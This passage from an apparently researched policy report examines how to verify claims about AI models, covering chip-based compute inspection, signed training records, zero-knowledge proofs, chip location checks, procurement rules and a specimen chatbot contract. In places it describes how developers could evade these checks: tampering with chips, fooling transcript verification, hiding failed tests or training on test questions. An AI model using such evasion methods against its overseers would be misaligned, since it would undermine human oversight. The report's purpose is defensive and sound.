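3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the settings, the data in order and copies of the weights at intervals. It gives the inspector digests of all this.
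4. The inspector picks chips at random from the register, checks their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the stored digests.
5. For each digest, the developer must produce the transcript that led to those weights. A computer cluster that both sides trust reruns a few short segments of the training and checks that the results come close to the recorded weights.
6. The same cluster checks whether the transcript breaks the rules, for example on total computation, type of data or the finished model's score on an agreed test.

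The chip maker has to sign the firmware, because otherwise a developer could install a version that records nothing.

The number of inspections is manageable. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and secretly continues a run for 10^25 operations beyond the limit. By Shavit's figures, finishing in 30 days would take about 3,860 chips, or 3.86% of the stock. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will record at least one. The inspector wants the chance of missing them all to be 10%:

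(1 − 0.0386 × 0.95)^s = 0.1, so s ≈ 62

Inspecting 62 chips that month would therefore give a 90% chance of catching the run. The arithmetic is the same as for a clean test, with chips in place of prompts. For a future world with ten million faster chips, Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of this size anywhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

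Step 5 is the weak point because researchers have fooled the existing methods of checking transcripts, and Shavit leaves a secure method as an open problem. Requiring developers to commit to their data and settings before training would help, since they couldn't yet know which weights the chips would record. The scheme also can't reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Once a forbidden model exists, people can copy it and run it on ordinary hardware without the inspector noticing.

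### Licenses, guarantees and treaties

Shavit's chips would keep records for later inspection. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes chips that would also enforce rules. A chip's user could claim, for example, that a training run used a certain dataset, and a TEE on the chip would supply signed evidence for a regulator to check. Separately, a security module would block the chip unless it had a current operating license, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. A smuggled chip would stop working when its license ran out. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

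Like the weekly statement that a laboratory's report is still valid, an operating license lapses unless someone renews it. A lapsed license stops the machine, but if the weekly statement lapsed, the health agency would have to decide whether to stop the chatbot.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general device, which would give each AI chip a separate "guarantee processor". The proposal comes from a three-part study for ARIA, a British government research agency. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also includes a secure enclosure among the components. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the processor would make verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behavior, which other countries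 could use to check compliance with an agreement.

"Behavior" here means what the chip computes. No device can guarantee that a chatbot will give good advice next month, but a guarantee that the vendor's chips will load only the model with digest A would be very useful to the health agency, because the vendor couldn't swap in another model between checks.

Rival countries may not trust any chip enough to rely on its signature alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore sets out six layers of verification, some on the chip, some elsewhere in the data center and some involving staff. Chips would issue certificates for their workloads, which inspectors could check against network traffic, sensor readings and a partial rerun of the work. Whistleblower programs would add evidence from staff. In the chatbot's case, an employee could reveal failed tests that the vendor had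 left off its list, which the agency's three signatures can't reveal.

### Signed records of training

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, and the security company Mithril have built a small working example of a training attestation. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes how it uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. The module records hashes of the server's software as it starts. A signed AI bill of materials then ties the training code and data to the resulting weights. Anyone who has the data can hash it and compare the result with the certificate.

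The demonstration covers fine-tuning but not training from scratch, and it works only with public data on Microsoft's cloud. Aguirre and Millet also claim too much for it. They write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. But the certificate identifies the inputs without showing whether they contain a backdoor, and Aguirre and Millet list detecting poisoned models and datasets as unfinished work.

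*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to check very large training runs. The developer publishes digests of its data, starting weights and model design before training, then digests of intermediate results at every step. An auditor's device on the network cables records digests of the data passing between machines. The auditor can challenge any step. The developer then reruns that step and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the design, data and weights it committed to produce both the published results and the recorded traffic. Without the auditor's device, a developer could invent consistent records for a run that never took place.

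Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system would cost the developer 2 to 10% of a $100 million training run, mostly for making the computation exactly repeatable. An earlier estimate for zero-knowledge proofs of training was about 500,000 times the cost of the training. Much of the saving comes from proving only the steps that the auditor picks. But these are projections for a system that the researchers expect to take about 36 months to build, and they list 13 unsolved problems. Their design also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers shape much of a chatbot's conduct and the one a health agency would care about most.

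### Where is the chip?

A chip's location is the compute claim closest to becoming a legal requirement in the United States. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the mechanism could involve inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip.

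These options differ greatly in strength, since a company's attestation about its own chips is another self-attestation. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" inspections and that Commerce could choose a different option. The first objection is a good one, because Shavit's arithmetic works only if the owner can't predict which chips the inspector will pick, and an owner who knows the date of a visit can move chips out beforehand.

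The bill had not become law by early December 2026. It was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defense act. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a set of chip measures for the act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, had called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA staff had privately said they could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing.

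NVIDIA has since weakened the association's argument. On November 30, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to show where the NVIDIA GPUs they rent out are located, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that NVIDIA gave no start date and that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Shanghai, but perhaps not from one just across the border in Malaysia.

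The speed of light makes a chip's location unusually easy to check. A server can send the chip a random number and time the signed reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can't be more than about 200 kilometers away, unless somebody has copied its key to another machine. How often a chatbot gives dangerous advice is harder to check because no comparable physical law limits it.

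### What vendors offer for inference

Most of these proposals concern training, but the health agency is buying a model's answers, which are produced during inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing inference, including seven for verification. The vendor counts below cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, based on their May 2026 documentation.

| Verification mechanism | Ansari's rating | Vendors, out of three | What a buyer would get |
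|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation that the model ran in a TEE | 2 to 3 years away | 1 | Google rents out protected machines, but its hosted Gemini service doesn't offer this |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | 5 to 10 years away | 0 | Nothing yet |
| Signed certificate for each answer | 5 to 10 years away | 0 | Nothing yet |
| Signed tool calls and reasoning | Deployable | 2 | A signature that the vendor's own system checks |
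| Reports of test results | Deployable | 2 | An unsigned report |
| Records of the sources behind an answer | Deployable | 3 | Citations that the model generated |
| Visible reasoning | Deployable | 3 | Text that may not reflect how the model reached its answer |

Ansari rates 15 of the 20 mechanisms as deployable, including four of these seven. "Deployable" means only that a major vendor already sells the underlying technology, and none of the four gives an outsider proof of anything. For example, Anthropic's signature on a model's reasoning lets Anthropic recognize the text when a developer sends it back. A second rater, who checked seven of the 20 ratings, rated signed tool calls and visible reasoning one step less ready.

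No vendor in the survey signs its test results. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation platform to close on November 30, 2026, which would leave only one of the three with a reporting service. Researchers have already built TEE prototypes that sign test results, and the zero-knowledge systems published in November work on large language models, so Ansari's view that signed results still need research looks too pessimistic. The main thing missing is a vendor willing to offer signed results as a product.

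Ansari's analysis of cheating gives a better reason to want signatures. Ansari rates only TEE attestation and signed tool calls as adequate against a moderately capable company that runs the model dishonestly. Filters, usage records and most other controls depend on the company's cooperation. None of the 20 controls is adequate against a state that runs its own machines.

### Surveillance, vendor power and tampering

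Critics worry that chips that can report on their users would become tools of surveillance. CNAS replies that its scheme needs no secret monitoring or back doors, because the user makes a claim and proves it without handing over sensitive data. Shavit limits his scheme to data-center chips and considers policing people's own computers unacceptable. These answers are reasonable for training but weaker for inference, where the records concern individual conversations. Ansari compares monitoring queries to communications surveillance. An agency can avoid most of the problem by asking for attestations of test results and of which model is in service, since neither requires a log of what the public typed.

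An operating license also gives whoever renews it the power to switch off a customer's machines. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility of requiring several parties to authorize a chip's use together. This would stop one company or government from approving a chip alone, but if every party had to agree, each would have a veto. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object more broadly that a treaty can't rest on hardware that a handful of firms own. As a remedy, Shavit proposes publishing the designs of the chips' security components so that outsiders can look for back doors. NVIDIA's location rule shows how much power one firm already has, since the company makes the chips, supplies the tracking software and sets the terms.

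The hardest objection to answer is that a chip's owner could tamper with it. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, but argues that most such attacks leave damage that an inspector would see. CNAS likewise suggests making chips tamper-evident first and tamper-proof later. The TEE.fail attack has since weakened this argument. It reads the traffic between a processor and its memory, so an inspector who examined only the processor might find nothing wrong.

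*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, so that an attacker couldn't succeed by defeating just one. But someone could tamper with the chip while designing or making it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the defenses against such tampering and finds that none is sufficient by itself.

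### What carries over to behavior

Computation is much easier to attest than behavior, because two competent inspectors who count a training run's operations should get nearly the same number, while a chatbot's failure rate depends on the test and the grader. But computation is only an indirect measure of danger. Ansari reports that the training computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take less than 4 × 10^23 three years from now, so an accurate count would be a weaker guide to what a model can do.

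Compute inspectors can also say with reasonable confidence that no forbidden run took place, because they have a finite register of chips to sample. Behavioral testers can't make this kind of negative claim about a chatbot, since nobody can list every conversation it might have.

The hardware methods and random sampling carry over well to claims about identity, such as which model is answering the public. Shavit also notes that inspectors can keep some of their checks secret, as nuclear inspectors do. A testing laboratory could likewise hold back some of its questions.

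Chip logs would be little help in finding tests that a vendor hides. The laboratory's 2,000 conversations would take a small model less than an hour and a half on one GPU. If that GPU recorded a snapshot every ten days on average, it would have about a 0.6% chance of recording one during the test. The method works for large training runs because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies commitments directly to behavior by proving how a finished model scores, rather than how the developer trained it. The auditor chooses the scoring rule, and then the developer commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test data only after that commitment, so the developer can't train the model on it. The developer then returns the score with a zero-knowledge proof. Proving the main operations for a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens of text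 took 131 seconds, although this figure comes from timing the components separately.

The scores in this system measure the probability a model assigns to a given piece of text. An auditor could use them to check whether a chatbot assigns a high probability to a safe reply. The health agency's test is harder to express as this kind of score because it grades replies that the chatbot writes itself.

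## What do regulators and public buyers require now?

As of early December 2026, the US government's AI purchasing rules, the state laws on leading AI developers, and the EU's AI Act do not require anyone to cryptographically sign claims about a model's behavior. They do require many ordinary statements about models, and a false one can be expensive. As a buyer, the US government relies less on vendors' test results than on its right to run its own tests. The EU comes closest to requiring a signed attestation because it will require signed test reports for some AI systems, but a handwritten signature will be enough.

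### GSA's clause

If the health agency is a US federal body and buys its chatbot through GSA, the AI clause that took effect on October 19, 2026 will normally apply. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing regulations that comes before formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026, memo RGO-2026-01) allows contracting officers to use a deviation immediately and requires them to use it from its effective date until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations. They can also add it to existing contracts.

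The clause covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents and similar products when a large language model (LLM) is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it. It doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, on November 6.

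*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the vendor's main duty concerning behavior is to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity and admit uncertainty. Because this duty covers only effort, a vendor that made reasonable efforts could comply even if its chatbot gave dangerous advice in 3% of risky conversations.

The government's own rights are stronger. It may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and it may suspend use of the model at any time. The health agency could run its own 2,000 conversations and switch the chatbot off if it disliked the result. It would know who ran the test and how many times it was attempted, which a vendor's report can't establish. But it would need people who can write and grade such a test, and every other agency buying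 the same chatbot would have to repeat the work or trust the health agency's result.

The vendor must also give notice within seven calendar days of a material change that makes outputs more biased or less truthful, weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance. This notice is an unusual behavioral claim because the vendor has to make it only when the change is for the worse. The requirement also relies on the vendor to detect the change, so a vendor that updates the chatbot without testing it may have nothing to report.

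The clause provides only for the vendor to notify the agency of updates. An agency would benefit from also comparing digests, which would catch updates that the vendor didn't report.

### From March to October

GSA published drafts in March and June before finalizing the text. The March draft is *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares it with the June draft.

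| | March draft | June draft | In force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Factual answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure them | A duty to ensure them | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Government tests | Allowed, with benchmarks it need not disclose | Same | Allowed |
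| Notice of worse behavior | Seven days | Seven days | Seven days |
| The contractor's duty over its suppliers | Full responsibility for their compliance | "Due diligence", shown by passing the terms on or obtaining attestations | "Best efforts" at due diligence, shown by passing the terms on, attestations and records |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Same | At any time |
| Vendor's share of shutdown costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | A cap for the contracting officer to fill in | At most 25% of the order |

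The March draft was the most specific about testing. It let the government test the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and required the vendor to supply tools to automate the tests. The tests would therefore include the agency's own system prompt. The draft also asked vendors to use reasonable effort to let the government try a major new model for 30 days before the vendor withdrew the old one, or 15 days for a minor version. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the final clause's combination of notice, access to the successor model and tests by the buyer.

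Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that the June draft was stricter than March's in one respect. It dropped the words "commercial efforts", so contractors would have had to ensure that a model followed the government's "unbiased AI principles". No vendor can honestly promise that an LLM will always be truthful, and the October wording is more realistic.

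The June draft also added the option to rely on suppliers' attestations. The company that sells a chatbot to the government often did not train the model. Under the draft, the seller could pass the clause's terms on to the developer by contract or obtain an attestation, from someone with appropriate authority, that the developer had implemented them. Letson and colleagues call the attestation a practical alternative but warn that it relies heavily on the accuracy of other companies' statements.

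These are self-attestations about following contract terms, such as not training on government data. They needn't include a test result or identify the model by its digest. A reseller may summarize what the developer told it, and the agency may never see the original. A cryptographic signature would help because the agency could check that a statement was the developer's own, however many resellers had passed it along.

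When GSA published the June draft, it asked commenters whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign control. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), GSA had in mind cases where changes to a model could covertly affect government data, outputs or decisions even though the contractor stayed the same. Digests of the running model would be a direct way to detect such changes. The June draft also excused contractors from disclosing source code, weights or trade secrets. A digest of the weights reveals none of these, so GSA could have asked for one without reopening the argument over disclosure.

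### What the industry objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes the company as calling it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's AI does. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, argued that contractors can be responsible only for what they control.

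This is a fair objection to making Palantir guarantee that another company's model is truthful, but Palantir can still report which model it installed, with which system prompt and filters, and pass on the developer's signed test results.

NVIDIA complained that the draft clause put duties on publishers of open models who might never receive any government data. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) also called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. NVIDIA's Bruce Andrews wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA largely accepted this, and the final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

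The principle works well for protecting data, the clause's main purpose. It works less well for behavior, because the developer's training choices affect how a chatbot responds to a person in distress even if the developer never sees the conversation. If the health agency's vendor downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers, the developer owes the agency nothing under the clause. The vendor would have to test the model itself or pay a laboratory to do it.

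BSA, a software industry group, also objected to the government's secret benchmarks and asked for "widely available evaluation methods in lieu of undisclosed, bespoke government standards". Vendors need to know what counts as a failure, and GSA could tell them by publishing its grading rules and some sample questions, while keeping the rest of the test secret so that developers can't train on it.

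The final clause still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" but doesn't explain the term well enough to satisfy critics. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (*'Hallelujah'*, 2026) that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. This vagueness would also make the requirement impossible to attest, because a laboratory needs a written definition before it can sign a count of the answers that meet it.

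### A limit on new certifications

GSA's regulations limit when certifications can be required, an obstacle that hardly comes up in the argument over the clause. Under a rule in Koses's memo, the regulations must not require a certification from a bidder or contractor unless a federal statute, 41 U.S.C. 1304, allows it. That statute permits a new certification in an agency's purchasing regulations only if another law specifically imposes it or the head of the agency approves a written justification.

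If GSA wanted every AI vendor to certify its model's failure rate, it would therefore have to get that approval or persuade Congress to act. Asking vendors to deliver a laboratory's test report looks easier, because they would be supplying evidence rather than certifying compliance, though lawyers could still dispute that distinction. A contract for a single purchase is also more flexible than a regulation covering all purchases.

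### White House rules

GSA's clause fits within broader OMB rules for federal agencies, set out in two memoranda from April 2025. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI. For "high-impact" uses, an agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment and keep monitoring the system. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Under M-25-22, which governs purchasing, agencies are to write contracts that let them monitor and evaluate what they buy.

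Under M-25-21, the main statement about how a model behaves therefore comes from the agency, which both writes the assessment and relies on it. An agency that has already announced a chatbot has some reason to assess it favorably. Its assessment might cite the vendor's figures, but the memorandum does not require a digest to show which version those figures describe.

In July 2025, an executive order required agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. OMB's memorandum M-26-04, issued that December, turned the order into purchasing requirements. Agencies must obtain basic documents from the vendor, such as its acceptable use policy and a model card or similar summary, and can ask for more, including the results of bias tests. These are unsigned documents of the kind vendors already publish. GSA's final clause dropped most of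 its references to the principles but still requires contractors to supply related documentation and testing methods on request.

Executive Order 14409 provides for a different kind of evidence, a classified government assessment of AI models' cyber capabilities. Most public buyers will never see the findings. Secrecy makes sense because the report might explain how to attack computer networks, but it means the health agency could be using an assessed model without knowing the result, or even whether the assessment covered the version it bought. The assessor could sign a short public statement containing only the model's digest and a date, which would let buyers check the version without revealing any findings.

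Open models may receive less government attention. Will cites an August 2026 New York Times report in which White House officials said security risk reviews would cover only closed models for now.

### California, New York and Illinois

State laws regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models, whoever their customers are. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

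A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its assessment of those risks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

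These are behavioral claims about a narrow set of behaviors. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An example is a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. The law wouldn't require a developer to measure how often its chatbot gives bad advice to a person in distress.

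The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. It could easily publish a cryptographic digest of the full document along with the redacted one, which would let an investigator later confirm that the developer hadn't rewritten the hidden parts. SB 53 doesn't require this, or any digest of the model itself.

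New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has opened registration for large developers (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The act requires safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A company may well report before it has worked out which of several recent model versions was responsible. Digests in its server records would help it identify the version.

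Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These audits let an outsider check what the developer has written. But developers release models more often than once a year, so readers will want to know which versions the auditor examined. The auditor can show this by listing those versions' digests in the report and signing it.

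### Conformity in the EU

The EU's AI Act works like the rules for selling elevators or medical devices. The provider of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must compile technical documentation, assess whether the system meets the act's requirements, and sign an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years.

Three of the required documents come close to a behavioral attestation:

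- The instructions for use must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics behind it.
- The technical documentation must contain test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".
- The declaration of conformity must give the system's name and type, along with any other unambiguous reference that allows people to identify and trace it.

Because of the word "all", a provider that ran ten tests and filed only the clean report would be breaking the law, whereas a US vendor that did the same under GSA's clause might not be. A digest would also work well as the traceable reference. The act allows electronic signatures on the declaration but doesn't require the provider to cite a digest.

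The declaration is usually a self-attestation, because the provider carries out the assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses that the act lists. An outside body, called a notified body, is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices that already need outside approval. National authorities can demand the documentation afterward. A provider that substantially modifies the system must repeat the assessment.

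The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them that year in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. They will now apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. Even then, they may not cover the health agency's chatbot. An AI system is high-risk if it triages emergency patients or decides who qualifies for care, but probably not if it only gives general information.

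The act's rules for general-purpose models are already in force. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and it can demand the documents or test a model itself. Those documents go to regulators, so a public buyer sees the results only if the developer chooses to share them.

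### When a statement is false

The False Claims Act is the strongest legal tool in the United States against dishonest federal contractors. It applies when a company knowingly submits a false claim for payment or uses a false statement material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud.

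A company that loses must pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of about $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim at 2025 rates. If the vendor charged the health agency $100,000 a month for a year and a court found the chatbot worthless, the damages could reach $3.6 million. Penalties for twelve false invoices would add at least $170,000. The vendor would argue that a chatbot with a higher failure rate was still worth something, and the two sides would dispute how much.

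The act also covers anyone who causes another company to submit a false claim. A model developer that gave a reseller a false attestation could therefore be liable even without its own government contract. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered, which gives those who know about hidden test results a reason to come forward.

The statement must also be material, meaning capable of influencing the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government keeps paying when it knows a requirement has not been met, that is strong evidence the requirement was not material. An agency that lets a chatbot continue under a waiver should therefore record why, and what it would have done if it had known about the unmet requirement earlier.

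It would be hard to base such a case on "reasonable efforts", because the vendor can nearly always point to some effort. An exact count of failures would be a much better basis.

The state laws rely on fines. California's SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following their own frameworks, but exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

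In the EU, a provider that breaks the rules for high-risk AI systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for giving the authorities misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. Developers of general-purpose models face up to €15 million or 3% for breaking the rules that apply to them or for giving misleading information. EU purchasing law lets a public buyer exclude a bidder that negligently gives it misleading information likely to affect the award.

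Victims may also have a claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and covers medically recognized psychological harm. If a company refuses a court's order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume its product was defective. A complete record of test results could help a vendor's defense in such a case or badly damage it.

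### What a signature would add in court

To win a case over a false test result, the agency has to show who made the statement, exactly what it said, which product it described and that it was false. Under the False Claims Act, the agency also has to show that the vendor knew the statement was false or should have checked. A signed attestation is strong evidence on the first three points, because the vendor can't easily claim that somebody altered the statement or that it described an earlier version of the product.

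A signature doesn't show that the result was false or what any employee knew, especially if a program signs reports automatically. A report that an officer reviewed and signed with a personal key would be better evidence of what that officer knew.

Since 2017, US federal court rules have allowed a qualified person to authenticate a digital copy in writing, typically by confirming that its digest matches the original's. No witness has to appear just for that purpose, but the other side can still challenge what the document means.

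Under EU law, a company such as a testing laboratory can use a qualified electronic seal, which relies on a certificate from a provider under government supervision. Courts must presume that the sealed data is intact and came from that company, so anyone who disputes this has to produce evidence. A qualified timestamp creates a similar presumption about the date. A signature from a key the laboratory made itself is still admissible, but the laboratory may have to prove that the signature is reliable, so the seal would be worth the extra trouble for a European laboratory.

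The table shows where a signed attestation could fit into each set of rules without changing who is responsible for the claim.

| Claim | Who makes it | Who can check it | Penalty if it is false | Where a signed attestation could attach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier follows GSA's clause | The supplier | The contractor and the agency | Suspension or termination; False Claims Act liability | The supplier's statement, with the digest of the model it provides |
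| An update has made the model worse (GSA) | The contractor | The agency, with its own tests | Same | The notice, with digests and test results for both versions |
| A high-impact AI system is fit for use (OMB) | The agency | The agency's own overseers | Internal consequences; none for the vendor unless it misled the agency | The agency's test results, so that other agencies can reuse them |
| A model has certain cyber capabilities (Executive Order 14409) | The federal government | Officials with clearance | None for the vendor, which doesn't make the claim | A public note giving the digest and the date, with the findings kept secret |
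| A frontier model's catastrophic risks (SB 53) | The large developer | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | The published report, with digests of the model and of the unredacted version |
| A critical safety incident occurred (RAISE, from 2027) | The large developer | New York State | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The incident report, with the digest of the version involved |
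| The findings of a yearly audit (SB 315, from 2028) | An independent auditor | Illinois | State enforcement | The audit report, with digests of the versions examined |
| A high-risk system meets the EU's requirements (from December 2027) | The provider | National authorities and sometimes a notified body | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | The signed test reports, and the traceable reference in the declaration |
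| A general-purpose model's evaluation results (EU) | The model's developer | The European Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | The evaluation results in the technical documentation |

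## What would a workable requirement say?

The health agency can write its own terms into the contract for the chatbot without waiting for lawmakers. The terms should require signed evidence from a test that the agency designs, because a signed promise that the chatbot is safe would be almost impossible to check.

### A specimen for the chatbot

| Term | What the contract requires | What it prevents |
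|---|---|---|
| Test | Each attempt uses 10,000 conversations, drawn at random from a collection that the vendor can't read. The agency publishes the grading rules and 50 samples, and may replace the test on 60 days' notice. | The vendor picks an easy test or trains on the questions |
| Pass mark | The chatbot passes with 78 failures or fewer. After three failed attempts in 90 days, the vendor must wait another 90, even if it changed the chatbot between attempts. | A lucky result |
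| Record of runs | The laboratory logs every run before starting it and adds the result afterward. The vendor lists all other safety tests it commissioned on the same version. | The vendor hides its failures |
| Configuration | The laboratory's report gives digests of the weights, system prompt, filters, tools and settings. Each day, the vendor supplies hardware evidence that the same configuration is running. | The vendor sells a different chatbot from the one tested |
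| Signers | The agency names the laboratories it accepts, then chooses and pays one of them. | The vendor shops for a lenient laboratory |
| Expiry | A report lasts 90 days unless the laboratory withdraws it sooner. | The agency relies on an old result |
| Changes | The vendor gives 14 days' notice of routine updates. It reports urgent repairs and newly confirmed weaknesses within 24 hours. | Silent updates and known but unreported jailbreaks |
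| Gaps | The vendor lists the languages, age groups and uses that nobody tested, and any results it is withholding. | The agency assumes that the test covered everyone |
| Remedy | If the report lapses, the vendor restores a version with a current report within 24 hours, or the agency stops paying. The vendor refunds its fees for any period when it knowingly served an untested version. | A breach without consequences |

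The test is five times the size of the laboratory's original one because a small test is more likely to reject a good chatbot by chance. Suppose the agency wants no more than a 5% chance of accepting a chatbot whose true failure rate is 1%. The first three rows below give the most failures the agency could allow, and the last row gives the specimen's stricter limit.

| Conversations | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.7% |
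|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 12 | 4% | 36% |
| 5,000 | 38 | 5% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 5% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 78 | 1% | 85% |

With 2,000 conversations, a chatbot comfortably better than the limit would fail the test about two-thirds of the time. The specimen uses 78 instead of 83 because it allows three attempts. At 83, a chatbot with a 1% failure rate would have a 13% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, but at 78 the chance is about 4%. A chatbot with a 0.7% failure rate would almost certainly pass within three attempts.

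Computing the answers costs very little, but writing 10,000 conversations that really differ from one another is expensive, so several agencies would do well to share a collection.

The configuration term is the hardest to meet today, because the leading hosted services don't offer hardware evidence of which model is running. Until they do, the agency could accept a dated statement from a company officer that lists the digests, and compare the chatbot's answers with a sample from the test. This is weaker than hardware evidence, because it relies on the officer's honesty and on the vendor not recognizing the agency's prompts.

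### Four ways to put it into law or practice

A mandate would forbid agencies to buy, or vendors to sell, certain chatbots without a current report. It would reach vendors who would never volunteer, but it would give them a reason to optimize for the test. Wasi and colleagues favor mandatory technical standards for high-risk systems, but warn that a badly designed mandate can produce strategic behavior instead of safety. For lower-risk systems they suggest "comply or explain", which lets a company depart from the standard if it publicly justifies doing so.

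With a purchasing preference, the agency might award ten of a bid's 100 points for a signed report. A small vendor without one could still win on price or quality. A preference seems about right for a tool that summarizes meetings, but too weak for a chatbot that talks to people in distress. For the chatbot, the agency should make the report a condition of the contract.

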